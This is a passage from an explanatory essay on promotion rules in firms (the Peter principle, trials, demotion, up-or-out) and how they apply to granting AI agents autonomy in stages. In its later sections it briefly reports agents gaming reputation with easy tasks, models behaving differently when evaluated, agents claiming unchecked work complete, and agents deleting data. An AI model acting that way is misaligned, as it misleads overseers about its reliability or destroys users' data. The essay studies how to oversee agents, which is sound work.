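| Merit | +0.1% | +21.8% | 88% |
| 70% merit, 30% seniority | −0.3% | +20.5% | 86% |
| Random | −2.4% | +9.0% | 52% |
| Seniority | −3.1% | +8.0% | 52% |
| Merit with demotion | +3.8% | +21.1% | 62% |
| Merit with training | +8.7% | +31.7% | 63% |

Promotion on merit led to the most drops in performance, which Rajguru and colleagues count as strong evidence of the Peter principle. Yet it left the firm more efficient than promoting at random or by seniority did, even when the jobs differed sharply. Both results can hold because someone whose performance falls from 0.95 to 0.80 after a promotion still does the new job much better than someone who stays at 0.50. A drop in performance is therefore a poor test of whether a promotion was a mistake, as Lazear also argued.

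Even the jobs that change sharply between levels are more alike than the Peter hypothesis assumes. For new recruits, the weights that Rajguru and colleagues gave each skill imply a correlation of 0.84 between performance on the first and second levels, 0.50 between the second and third, and more than 0.9 for each step above that. So people who do well on one level are still better-than-average candidates for the next. Sales seems to be a harsher case, because better sellers tended to become worse managers.

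Most of the damage in the simulation occurred at the lowest steps. Under merit promotion, workers lost an average of 0.15 at each of the first two steps, where the work shifts from technical skill to management and compliance. They gained about 0.01 at the top two steps, where the old and new jobs are both mostly management. A firm that can offer only a few trials or training places should probably use them for the promotions that change the work most.

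#### Demotion and training in the model

In the version with demotion, the firm promotes on merit but demotes a worker if her performance falls by at least 0.05 after promotion. It then bars her from promotion for the rest of the simulation and promotes the best remaining candidate. Efficiency fell slightly while the firm was identifying the first workers unsuited to their new jobs, then rose above its starting level.

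When jobs changed gradually, however, demotion did slightly worse than merit alone. One likely reason is that the firm compares a promoted worker with her own past performance instead of with the person who would replace her. Rajguru and colleagues describe a worker who scored 0.98 on the first level and 0.88 on the second. Under the demotion rule, the firm would have sent her back, although the average recruit would score only about 0.5 on the second level.

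Training raised efficiency most. Each time the firm promotes someone, her technical and management skills each rise by

C(1 − C),

where C is her current level of that skill. A skill of 0.5 therefore rises to 0.75, while one of 0.9 rises only to 0.99. The training costs nothing and never fails, so its lead over the other rules doesn't tell a real firm whether a management course is worth the money.

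Training also can't make up for a skill it doesn't cover. One worker reached the third level with a compliance skill of only 0.04. Training had raised his technical and management skills to the maximum, but his performance still fell from 0.91 to 0.64, because compliance makes up 30% of the third-level job.

Rajguru and colleagues also describe two earlier extensions of the first simulation. Fetta and colleagues added social networks, envy and a sense of unfairness, and found a smaller Peter effect. Farias and colleagues let workers gradually learn the skills their current job required. If workers learned fast enough, promoting the best workers again did better than promoting at random.

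All these results depend on invented skills and job descriptions. The simulation by Rajguru and colleagues also uses a single random starting population, so the small gap between promoting on merit and promoting on a mixture of merit and seniority means little. The simulations are most useful for showing that the best promotion rule depends on how much competence carries over from one job to the next, which a firm has to find out for itself.

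### Rewarding people without promoting them

A firm that promotes people mainly to reward them could reward them in other ways. Pluchino and colleagues recommend rewarding good work with higher pay or freer hours and deciding on promotions separately. They give the example of a hospital that makes an excellent surgeon its director, and may end up with both a worse surgeon and a worse director.

Performance pay is the design with some field evidence. In Benson and colleagues' data, it was associated with a weaker link between sales and promotion, but the problem remained, so pay evidently doesn't replace everything people want from a promotion.

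In theory, pay could do more than this. Lazear shows that if workers know their own ability, and the firm pays them for what they produce in either job, they will choose the job that suits them. A good seller who would manage badly would earn less as a manager. This fails when pay depends on job title, because a bad manager then earns as much as a good one. It also requires workers to judge their own ability well, which many of Dickinson and Villeval's students did not, and firms to measure output, which is harder for managers than for sellers.

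A parallel career ladder lets a firm promote specialists without making them managers. A software engineer, for instance, can rise to senior and then principal engineer, with a manager's pay and status but nobody to manage. In Rajguru and colleagues' simulation, one worker scored 0.98 in a technical job, but his performance fell to 0.76 after three promotions. They think he would have been more valuable in technical work. With a specialist ladder, the firm could have kept him there without freezing his pay.

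The case for these ladders rests mainly on practice and on this reasoning. They can fail if managers still have more influence or better pay, because ambitious specialists will then keep applying for management jobs. Managers also have less reason to be strict about specialist titles. In Fairburn and Malcomson's model, a manager gives honest ratings because a bad promotion would hurt him later, but a generous title for someone who keeps doing the same work will hardly affect him. Firms could limit this problem by having people from other departments decide who gets these titles. Some of the old mismatch also returns if senior specialists have to train juniors or plan work across several teams.

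Pluchino and colleagues cite one real company that applied similar ideas. Ricardo Semler took over Semco, a Brazilian firm close to bankruptcy, in the 1980s. He rotated people between tasks, introduced a system of rewards and kept hierarchy to a minimum. Semco grew from 90 employees to 3,000. But Semler changed many things at once, and we can't tell from a single success which of them mattered.

### Trial periods and demotion

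A trial period shows the firm how someone performs in the new job, so it can reveal both that their past success was luck and that they don't suit the new role. Firms often call this an acting or interim appointment, and confirm it only if the results are good. Rajguru and colleagues treat such appointments as a less stigmatizing substitute for demotion, because an acting manager who returns to her old job has not officially been demoted. Their evidence is the same simulation, in which the firm learns instantly and exactly how well each person does in the new job.

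A trial can also reveal ability that nobody expected. Maria Callas's career took off in 1949, when she replaced a sick singer in a role she had never sung. Pluchino and colleagues use her story to support random promotion, but it fits acting appointments better, since the opera house had committed to her only for a short run. Her story also can't show how often such trials succeed, because stand-ins who sang badly did not become famous.

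Trial results usually overstate how well a manager will perform later. In Lazear's model, people work harder before a promotion decision than after it, and an acting manager has a strong incentive to work late during a three-month trial. Luck also affects the results, so if the firm confirms only those who did well, their performance will on average fall afterwards. The standard for passing a trial should therefore be somewhat higher than the performance the firm needs in the long run. Three months may also be too short to tell whether a manager is developing her staff or wearing them out.

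#### Why firms seldom demote

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset suggested in 1910 that the state should demote all public employees by one level because it had promoted them until they became incompetent, but few employers have adopted such a policy.

The sales firms kept weak managers about as long as strong ones, so Lazear's explanation that most promotions are correct can't be the whole one. The firms may not have known which managers were weak, since Benson and colleagues could estimate how good a manager was only by following workers who changed managers.

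Besides hurting morale, demotion can be impractical, because the firm may already have given the old job to someone else. The risk of demotion also makes promotion a less attractive prize. In the earlier example from Lazear and Rosen's model, the winner had to receive about $177,000 more than the loser. If there were a one-in-four chance that the firm would later return the winner to her old pay, for reasons unrelated to how hard she competed, the gap would have to rise to $236,000 to motivate people as much as before.

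Some firms limit the damage by letting a demoted manager keep her pay, and sometimes her title, for a while after she returns to her old work. Rajguru and colleagues call these moves pay-protected reassignments. When a sales manager goes back to selling, the firm pays a manager's salary for a salesperson's work, but it regains a salesperson and can put someone else in charge of the team.

A firm could also plan for demotions from the start. Lazear notes that if most workers suit the difficult job, the firm should put everyone in it at first and then demote those who do poorly. Demotion would then be routine and probably carry less stigma.

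### A slow rise and a sharp cut

In *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), Brian Christian and Tom Griffiths proposed another form of routine demotion, based on how computers share the internet. Because the network's capacity isn't known in advance, a computer sending data raises its speed by a small fixed amount as long as the data arrives. When some goes missing, it halves its speed and starts to climb again. Engineers call this additive increase, multiplicative decrease. Under Christian and Griffiths's proposal, an organization would regularly move each employee either up or down, so nobody would stay long in a job that is too hard for them.

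Suppose a worker can do every job up to level 8 but fails at level 9. A successful year has a value equal to her job level, and a failed year is worth nothing.

| What the firm does after she fails | Her levels from year to year | Failed years | Average value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her there | 9, 9, 9 … | All | 0 |
| Moves her down one level | 8, 9, 8, 9 … | 1 in 2 | 4 |
| Halves her level, rounding down | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 4 … | 1 in 6 | 5 |
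| Returns her to level 8 for good | 8, 8, 8 … | None | 8 |

The sharp cut does better than the small one because it makes failures much rarer, even though she spends several years in jobs that are too easy for her. Its advantage grows if a failed year also does damage. But a firm does much better than with either cut if it remembers the level where she failed and keeps her one level below it. Networks have to keep testing their limits because their spare capacity changes from moment to moment. People's abilities usually change slowly, so a firm gains less by retesting them every few years.

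The proposal would also be hard to carry out in a firm. The firm would need a vacancy at level 4 in the year she fails at level 9, and her old team would need a new manager each time she moved. The proposal makes most sense for temporary responsibilities, such as the size of project a person leads, which a firm can expand and shrink without changing anyone's rank.

### Up or out

Some firms dismiss people instead of demoting them. The best-known example is the Cravath system, which the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore developed. The firm hires mainly recent law graduates, fills its senior posts from within, and dismisses people who do not advance. Other employers have similar "up-or-out" rules, and universities apply one when they deny a lecturer tenure.

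An up-or-out rule stops people from staying in jobs they do badly. A school with this rule would have dismissed B. Lunt, the struggling principal Peter and Hull describe, once it was clear that he would rise no further. The rule also opens up jobs for younger staff, and it gives the firm a reason to promote people who deserve it, because the firm would lose them if it refused the promotion to save money.

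But an up-or-out rule doesn't make the promotion decision more accurate, and it makes its errors more harmful to the firm. In the earlier example, a firm promotes the top 16% of its workers, and a result is half ability and half luck. Under an up-or-out rule, the other 84% have to leave. About two in five of them had above-average results that fell short of the standard for promotion. Since half of an above-average result is probably ability, these workers are likely to be better than the new recruits who replace them. If the firm only wanted to improve its junior staff, it would dismiss only those with below-average results.

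People who miss promotion have had worse luck than average, so on average they should improve the following year. Under an up-or-out rule they have to leave, so another employer benefits from the improvement. Lazear predicts that academics who are refused tenure will do better at their next university than at the first. He adds that this would be hard to observe, because their new colleagues may be less helpful to their work and people who have lost hope of promotion may try less hard.

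The waste is worse when the senior job needs different skills from the junior one. A lawyer may be excellent at research and drafting but poor at bringing in clients, which a partner has to do. She would do well for decades as an associate, but under the Cravath system she has to leave, however good her drafting is. A school with the same rule would lose a fine teacher because he would make a bad principal. The rule does least harm where the junior job is mainly preparation for the senior one and new recruits learn the junior job quickly.

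## How can these designs be applied to AI agents?

An AI agent doesn't resent a demotion, and it won't leave if its owner passes it over for promotion. The designs that firms find hardest to use with employees are therefore often the easiest to use with agents, while some of the other designs become unnecessary.

### Which designs carry over

Trial periods and demotion apply best to AI agents, because the furniture seller can take complaints away from her email assistant in a minute without finding it other work. She can also test it on last December's complaints and compare its answers with the ones she sent, which no firm can do with a candidate for sales manager.

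Taking work back from an agent is easy only if somebody can still do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests giving people some tasks that an agent could handle, so that they can still do the work and judge it. If the owner answers one complaint in ten herself, she loses a little time but could take over the rest at short notice.

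Performance pay and specialist ladders serve no purpose as rewards for an AI agent, but the idea of keeping good performers at the work they do well still applies. If the assistant is good at booking appointments but poor at handling complaints, the owner can leave it on appointments indefinitely without giving it a raise or a new title. An up-or-out rule would only make her discard a good booking assistant.

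Random promotion also isn't justified for AI agents. In Pluchino and colleagues' simulation, promoting the best performers hurt the organization because they left jobs they were good at. An agent can keep doing its old job when it is given a new one, and its owner can try it on the new job to see whether its competence carries over.

Training partly carries over to AI agents, because the owner can write better instructions or supply examples of good replies. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes storing every human correction so that the agent can consult similar cases later. Stored corrections can change the agent's behaviour within hours, and the owner can undo the change because the underlying model stays the same. But each change also makes the agent slightly different from the one that earned the track record.

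Longer records have the same weakness. An agent builds up a record quickly, but the record is good evidence only while the model, the tools and the task stay the same. If the vendor replaces the model after 300 faultless appointments, the owner's record is of a model she no longer uses.

Christian and Griffiths's slow rise and sharp cut, which suited computer networks better than people, also suits agents somewhat better than people, because agents don't have to wait for vacancies and their abilities can change overnight. The owner should keep the assistant one level below the one at which it failed until a new model arrives, then test that level again. Rajguru and colleagues' simulated firm had a similar rule, which stopped demoted workers from going straight back into the same vacancy.

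Employees also have something to lose, a safeguard that firms don't have with AI agents. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that consequences help govern how people use delegated authority, and that because an AI system has no such stake, firms must rely more on limits to its authority. A clerk with a company card is careful partly because she could lose her job for misusing it. The prospect of demotion doesn't make an AI assistant careful in the same way, though demoting it can prevent its next mistake.

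Tomašev and colleagues are more hopeful about incentives. They imagine a market in which an agent with a damaged reputation would earn less in the future, giving it a reason to be reliable. This could influence the company that runs the agent and collects the money, but it does little for the furniture seller, because one shop's bad experience will hardly affect her vendor's sales.

### A policy for the email assistant

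When the furniture seller first promoted her assistant, she made three changes in quick succession. She gave it new work, connected it to the accounts and stopped reading its messages. Suppose she starts again and makes one change at a time. If the results get worse, she will know which change to reverse. She reduces checking last, because she needs it to see whether the other changes worked.

| Step | What changes | What limits the harm |
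|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer last December's complaints | Kind of work | Nobody receives the replies |
| 2. Draft replies to new complaints | Live customers | She reads every draft |
| 3. Recommend refunds | Difficulty | She pays them herself |
| 4. Pay refunds of up to $50 | Access | She approves each one |
| 5. Pay them without asking | Checking | Payments wait a day, and she checks a random sample |

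The early steps use copies and drafts because she can discard them. Tomašev and colleagues similarly class drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible, and they want stricter limits on irreversible actions. The one-day wait at step 5 keeps a refund reversible long enough to catch some mistakes. For sensitive systems, Tomašev and colleagues would also grant access only for the duration of a task. Here the assistant would get permission to refund one order and lose it afterwards, so it could not misuse that permission in a later job.

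#### Setting the standard

The track record she should require depends on how much a mistake would cost. The table assumes, as in the earlier cost calculation, that an appointment is worth $5 and a well-handled complaint $15. The last column gives the number of consecutive successes that an assistant below the required rate would have less than a 5% chance of achieving.

| Cost of a mistake | Success rate needed | Successes in a row |
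|---|---|---|
| $5 | 49% | 5 |
| $50 | 84% | 18 |
| $250 | 96% | 76 |
| $1,000 | 99% | 296 |

At 200 complaints a year, she could collect 18 results in about five weeks. If only ten complaints a year involve a $1,000 refund, collecting 296 results for refunds of that size would take almost 30 years. She could include smaller refunds in the count, but only by assuming that the assistant handles large refunds as well as small ones. It is simpler to keep approving the large ones herself.

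#### Fixing the triggers for demotion

She should decide what would trigger a demotion before she sees any results. Otherwise she may excuse each failure because it is only slightly different from the last one, as she did when her $40 exception for refunds became $90.

One possible rule is to check 20 random replies a month and return the assistant to drafting if three or more are bad. An assistant that gets 95% right would fail this check about 8% of the time, while one that had slipped to 80% would fail it 79% of the time. If two bad replies were enough, the good assistant would fail 26% of the time, and she would often be investigating failures caused by chance. For refunds, a single payment to the wrong person is enough to remove the assistant's access, and she can set the payment system to do this automatically.

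The owner's checking also needs testing. Weber and Taneja warn that an agent may receive few corrections because it is competent or because its reviewer has stopped looking. They recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer notices. If a colleague slips ten bad replies into the owner's drafts and she catches four, she is probably missing real failures too. If she found two real failures in the last hundred replies, the true number is probably nearer five. Ten planted errors allow only a rough correction, but it is better than assuming she catches everything.

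#### Repeating the trial

When the vendor changes the model, the assistant goes back to step 1. This takes little time if she has kept the old complaints and added every case the assistant got wrong. A new model could answer 50 of them in minutes, and she could mark the answers in a morning. The assistant should also go back to step 1 after a major change to its instructions or tools. She needs to know when the model has changed, so a vendor that announces changes, or lets customers keep the old version for a while, is worth paying more for.

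### What a trial can reveal

Suppose the trial at each step consists of five tasks, and the agent must succeed at all of them. An agent that succeeds 64% of the time, as in the earlier example of 8-hour tasks, passes about 11% of these trials. One that succeeds 95% of the time passes about 77%. The trial screens out most poor matches but also rejects nearly a quarter of the good ones.

A ten-task trial that allows one failure would pass 8% of the poor agents and 91% of the good ones. It would pass fewer poor agents and more good ones than a shorter trial that requires a perfect score.

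How much the owner should trust a pass also depends on what she believed beforehand. If the two kinds of agent are equally likely, an agent that passes the five-task trial has an 88% chance of being the good kind. If only one agent in five is good, the chance is 64%.

An employee who failed a trial as manager would rarely get four more attempts, but an owner can easily run an agent through the same trial until the agent passes. The 64% agent has a 43% chance of passing at least one of five trials. The owner should therefore count the failed trials too, or wait to run another until she has a reason to expect a different result, such as a new model.

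Five successes are also too few to show that an agent is reliable enough for work where mistakes are very expensive. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will usually pass a five-task test, but if each mistake loses $250, it would still earn less from complaints than from appointments. She would need to test an agent on hundreds of tasks to tell whether its success rate is 95% or 99%.

The tasks must also differ from each other. GPT-5 always succeeded at some of METR's tasks and always failed at others, so testing the assistant five times on one complaint would mostly measure whether it can handle that complaint.

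### Proposals for staged autonomy

Several groups have published schemes that give agents independence in stages. They disagree about what should justify a promotion.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent may still work at a low level of autonomy. It also proposes certificates stating how autonomously an agent may operate. Weber and Taneja object that schemes like this don't specify when to move between levels. Wu and colleagues tried the levels in a pilot of their survey of programmers, but replaced them with a simple five-point scale because participants found the options slow and difficult to interpret.

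*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases an agent's level on how much accountability the organization is willing to assume. Its five levels run from "hands on", where the agent acts only when someone calls it, to "mind off". At the middle level, the agent carries out multi-step tasks, but people can interrupt it and reverse its actions. According to the paper, most real agents will probably stay at the first three levels. Under this rule, an excellent record cannot justify access if the organization is unwilling to be accountable for its misuse. But the level doesn't show whether the agent can do the work, so the organization still needs a trial to find out.

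Tomašev and colleagues would use an agent's reputation to decide how much freedom it gets. An agent that had earned little trust would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a good history would work with little intervention. They recognize that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. The furniture seller's assistant did this in January, though no one intended it. They propose replacing the single score with separate credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents.

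They would also delegate only work whose result somebody can verify, and break a task into smaller parts until somebody can. A complaint might become three jobs: find the order, compare the promised delivery date with the actual one, and draft a reply. The owner can check the first two against her records. Whether the customer deserves a refund would still be a matter of judgement, so splitting the task reduces the work that can't be verified but doesn't eliminate it.

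Weber and Taneja measure the share of an agent's outputs that a person had to correct, separately for each skill. To be promoted, an agent needs a correction rate that is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier, and a person must explicitly approve the promotion. If the organization has a validated quality score, the agent must also pass that. The agent is automatically demoted when its correction rate rises too far or when requests differ too much from those it has handled before.

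Requiring improvement causes two problems. An assistant that never needed a correction could not be promoted under the published formula, because its correction rate could not fall any further. An assistant whose true error rate never changed would meet the requirement almost half the time by luck. A fixed limit, applied to enough results, would be simpler and probably more reliable.

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) calls for independent proof that the work is finished, such as a test that ran after the agent's last edit. It proposes five levels of autonomy, each with its own evidence requirement. An organization would grant autonomy separately for each type of task and withdraw it automatically after events such as a model upgrade.

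They also found that in 45 real coding sessions, agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, and 186 of these (58%) had no check between the edit and the claim. The unchecked work may still be correct, but a user who judged the agent's track record by its own reports would count many unconfirmed successes.

None of these schemes has had its promotion rule tested. Weber and Taneja's pilot, which used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, showed that written guidance from a professional raised the quality of an agent's answers, as judged by another language model, but it did not promote or demote any agents. Khan and K S measured the lack of proof that their evidence requirements are meant to address, but not whether the requirements help. The case for earned autonomy still rests on reasoning and on its resemblance to trial periods in firms.

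### Objections

#### People stop reading approval requests

Steps 2 to 4 of the furniture seller's policy require her to approve everything, and people in that position tend to stop checking what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. It says the usual alternatives are a sandbox, which isolates the agent but must be reconfigured for each new capability, and a setting that skips all permission checks, which is unsafe in most situations.

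Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% of testers refused it, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have made almost no difference, since they refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed.

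The vendor ran this study on its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Even so, 13.6% is low enough to show that a person clicking "approve" can be a very weak safeguard.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, after the period covered by its figures on auto-approve. This reduced human checking for many users at once, regardless of their experience with the agent. Anthropic based the decision on its tests, which are better evidence about dangerous commands than one user's run of successes. But it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

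The best way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often, and only on things that matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of that gap must come from users who want a different plan rather than see a danger, but it suggests that they do read plans. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend letting low-risk work proceed and demanding more thought from people when the agent is uncertain or the stakes are high. The furniture seller gets about four complaints a week, so she is in a much better position to consider each one carefully than a programmer facing his fiftieth request of the afternoon.

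Showing people what they are approving would also help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, programmers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to let through four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. This may be because careful people are more likely both to inspect changes and to stop risky actions, so a preview of each action's effects still needs testing.

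#### Trials may not resemble live work

Summer Yue in effect ran a trial for weeks, but she learned nothing from it about how her agent would behave in a full inbox. Tests on copies can also miss other things. Last December's customers can't reply to the assistant, so step 1 won't show how it handles someone who gets angrier with each message. Tomašev and colleagues also cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated and performed differently.

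A trial should therefore match the real job in size as well as in kind. Yue could have given her agent a complete copy of her inbox, where deleting everything would have done no harm. Even a full copy can't reproduce every condition, so the furniture seller's policy has several live steps with small limits, and the seller keeps checking a random sample after the last step.

#### Slow promotion wastes useful work

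Anthropic argues that agents can handle more than people trust them with, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Its evidence is that the length of Claude Code's longest runs grew smoothly and that its own staff got better results while intervening less often.

Both findings suggest some unused capacity, but they don't show how much of it people should use. METR's five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic also cites, refers to a 50% success rate. On the furniture seller's figures, that rate would justify harder work only if a failure cost less than about $5.50. Anthropic's data also cover only its own models, used mostly for programming.

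People may not be most cautious about delegating the hardest work, either. When agents run by Anthropic's business customers worked on the simplest tasks, 87% of their actions involved a person in some way, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical in a long task, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users. Whatever the reason, some agents could be underused on simple work while others get too little supervision on difficult work.

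Caution still costs money. Suppose the assistant would handle 90% of complaints well and each failure would cost $25. It would earn an average of $11 per complaint, compared with $4.75 per appointment, so keeping it on appointments for another 200 tasks would forgo $1,250. A trial loses much less, because customers still get their replies and the owner spends only the time it takes to read the drafts. The owner would lose more by leaving the assistant at step 2 for a year after it has met the standard for step 3.

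Good limits could also lead people to promote agents sooner. Wu and colleagues asked programmers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 whose answers they could classify, 66% wanted more reliable agents and 59% wanted agents whose actions they could see, restrict or undo. But programmers who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards, and only 20% of all respondents kept or reviewed a log of what their agents did.

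Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, and would judge oversight by whether people can monitor an agent and step in when necessary. This approach is sensible for code that someone will test before release. It works less well for actions that finish before anyone can react, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. For those, the owner has to create time to intervene by delaying the action or keeping a backup that the agent can't reach.
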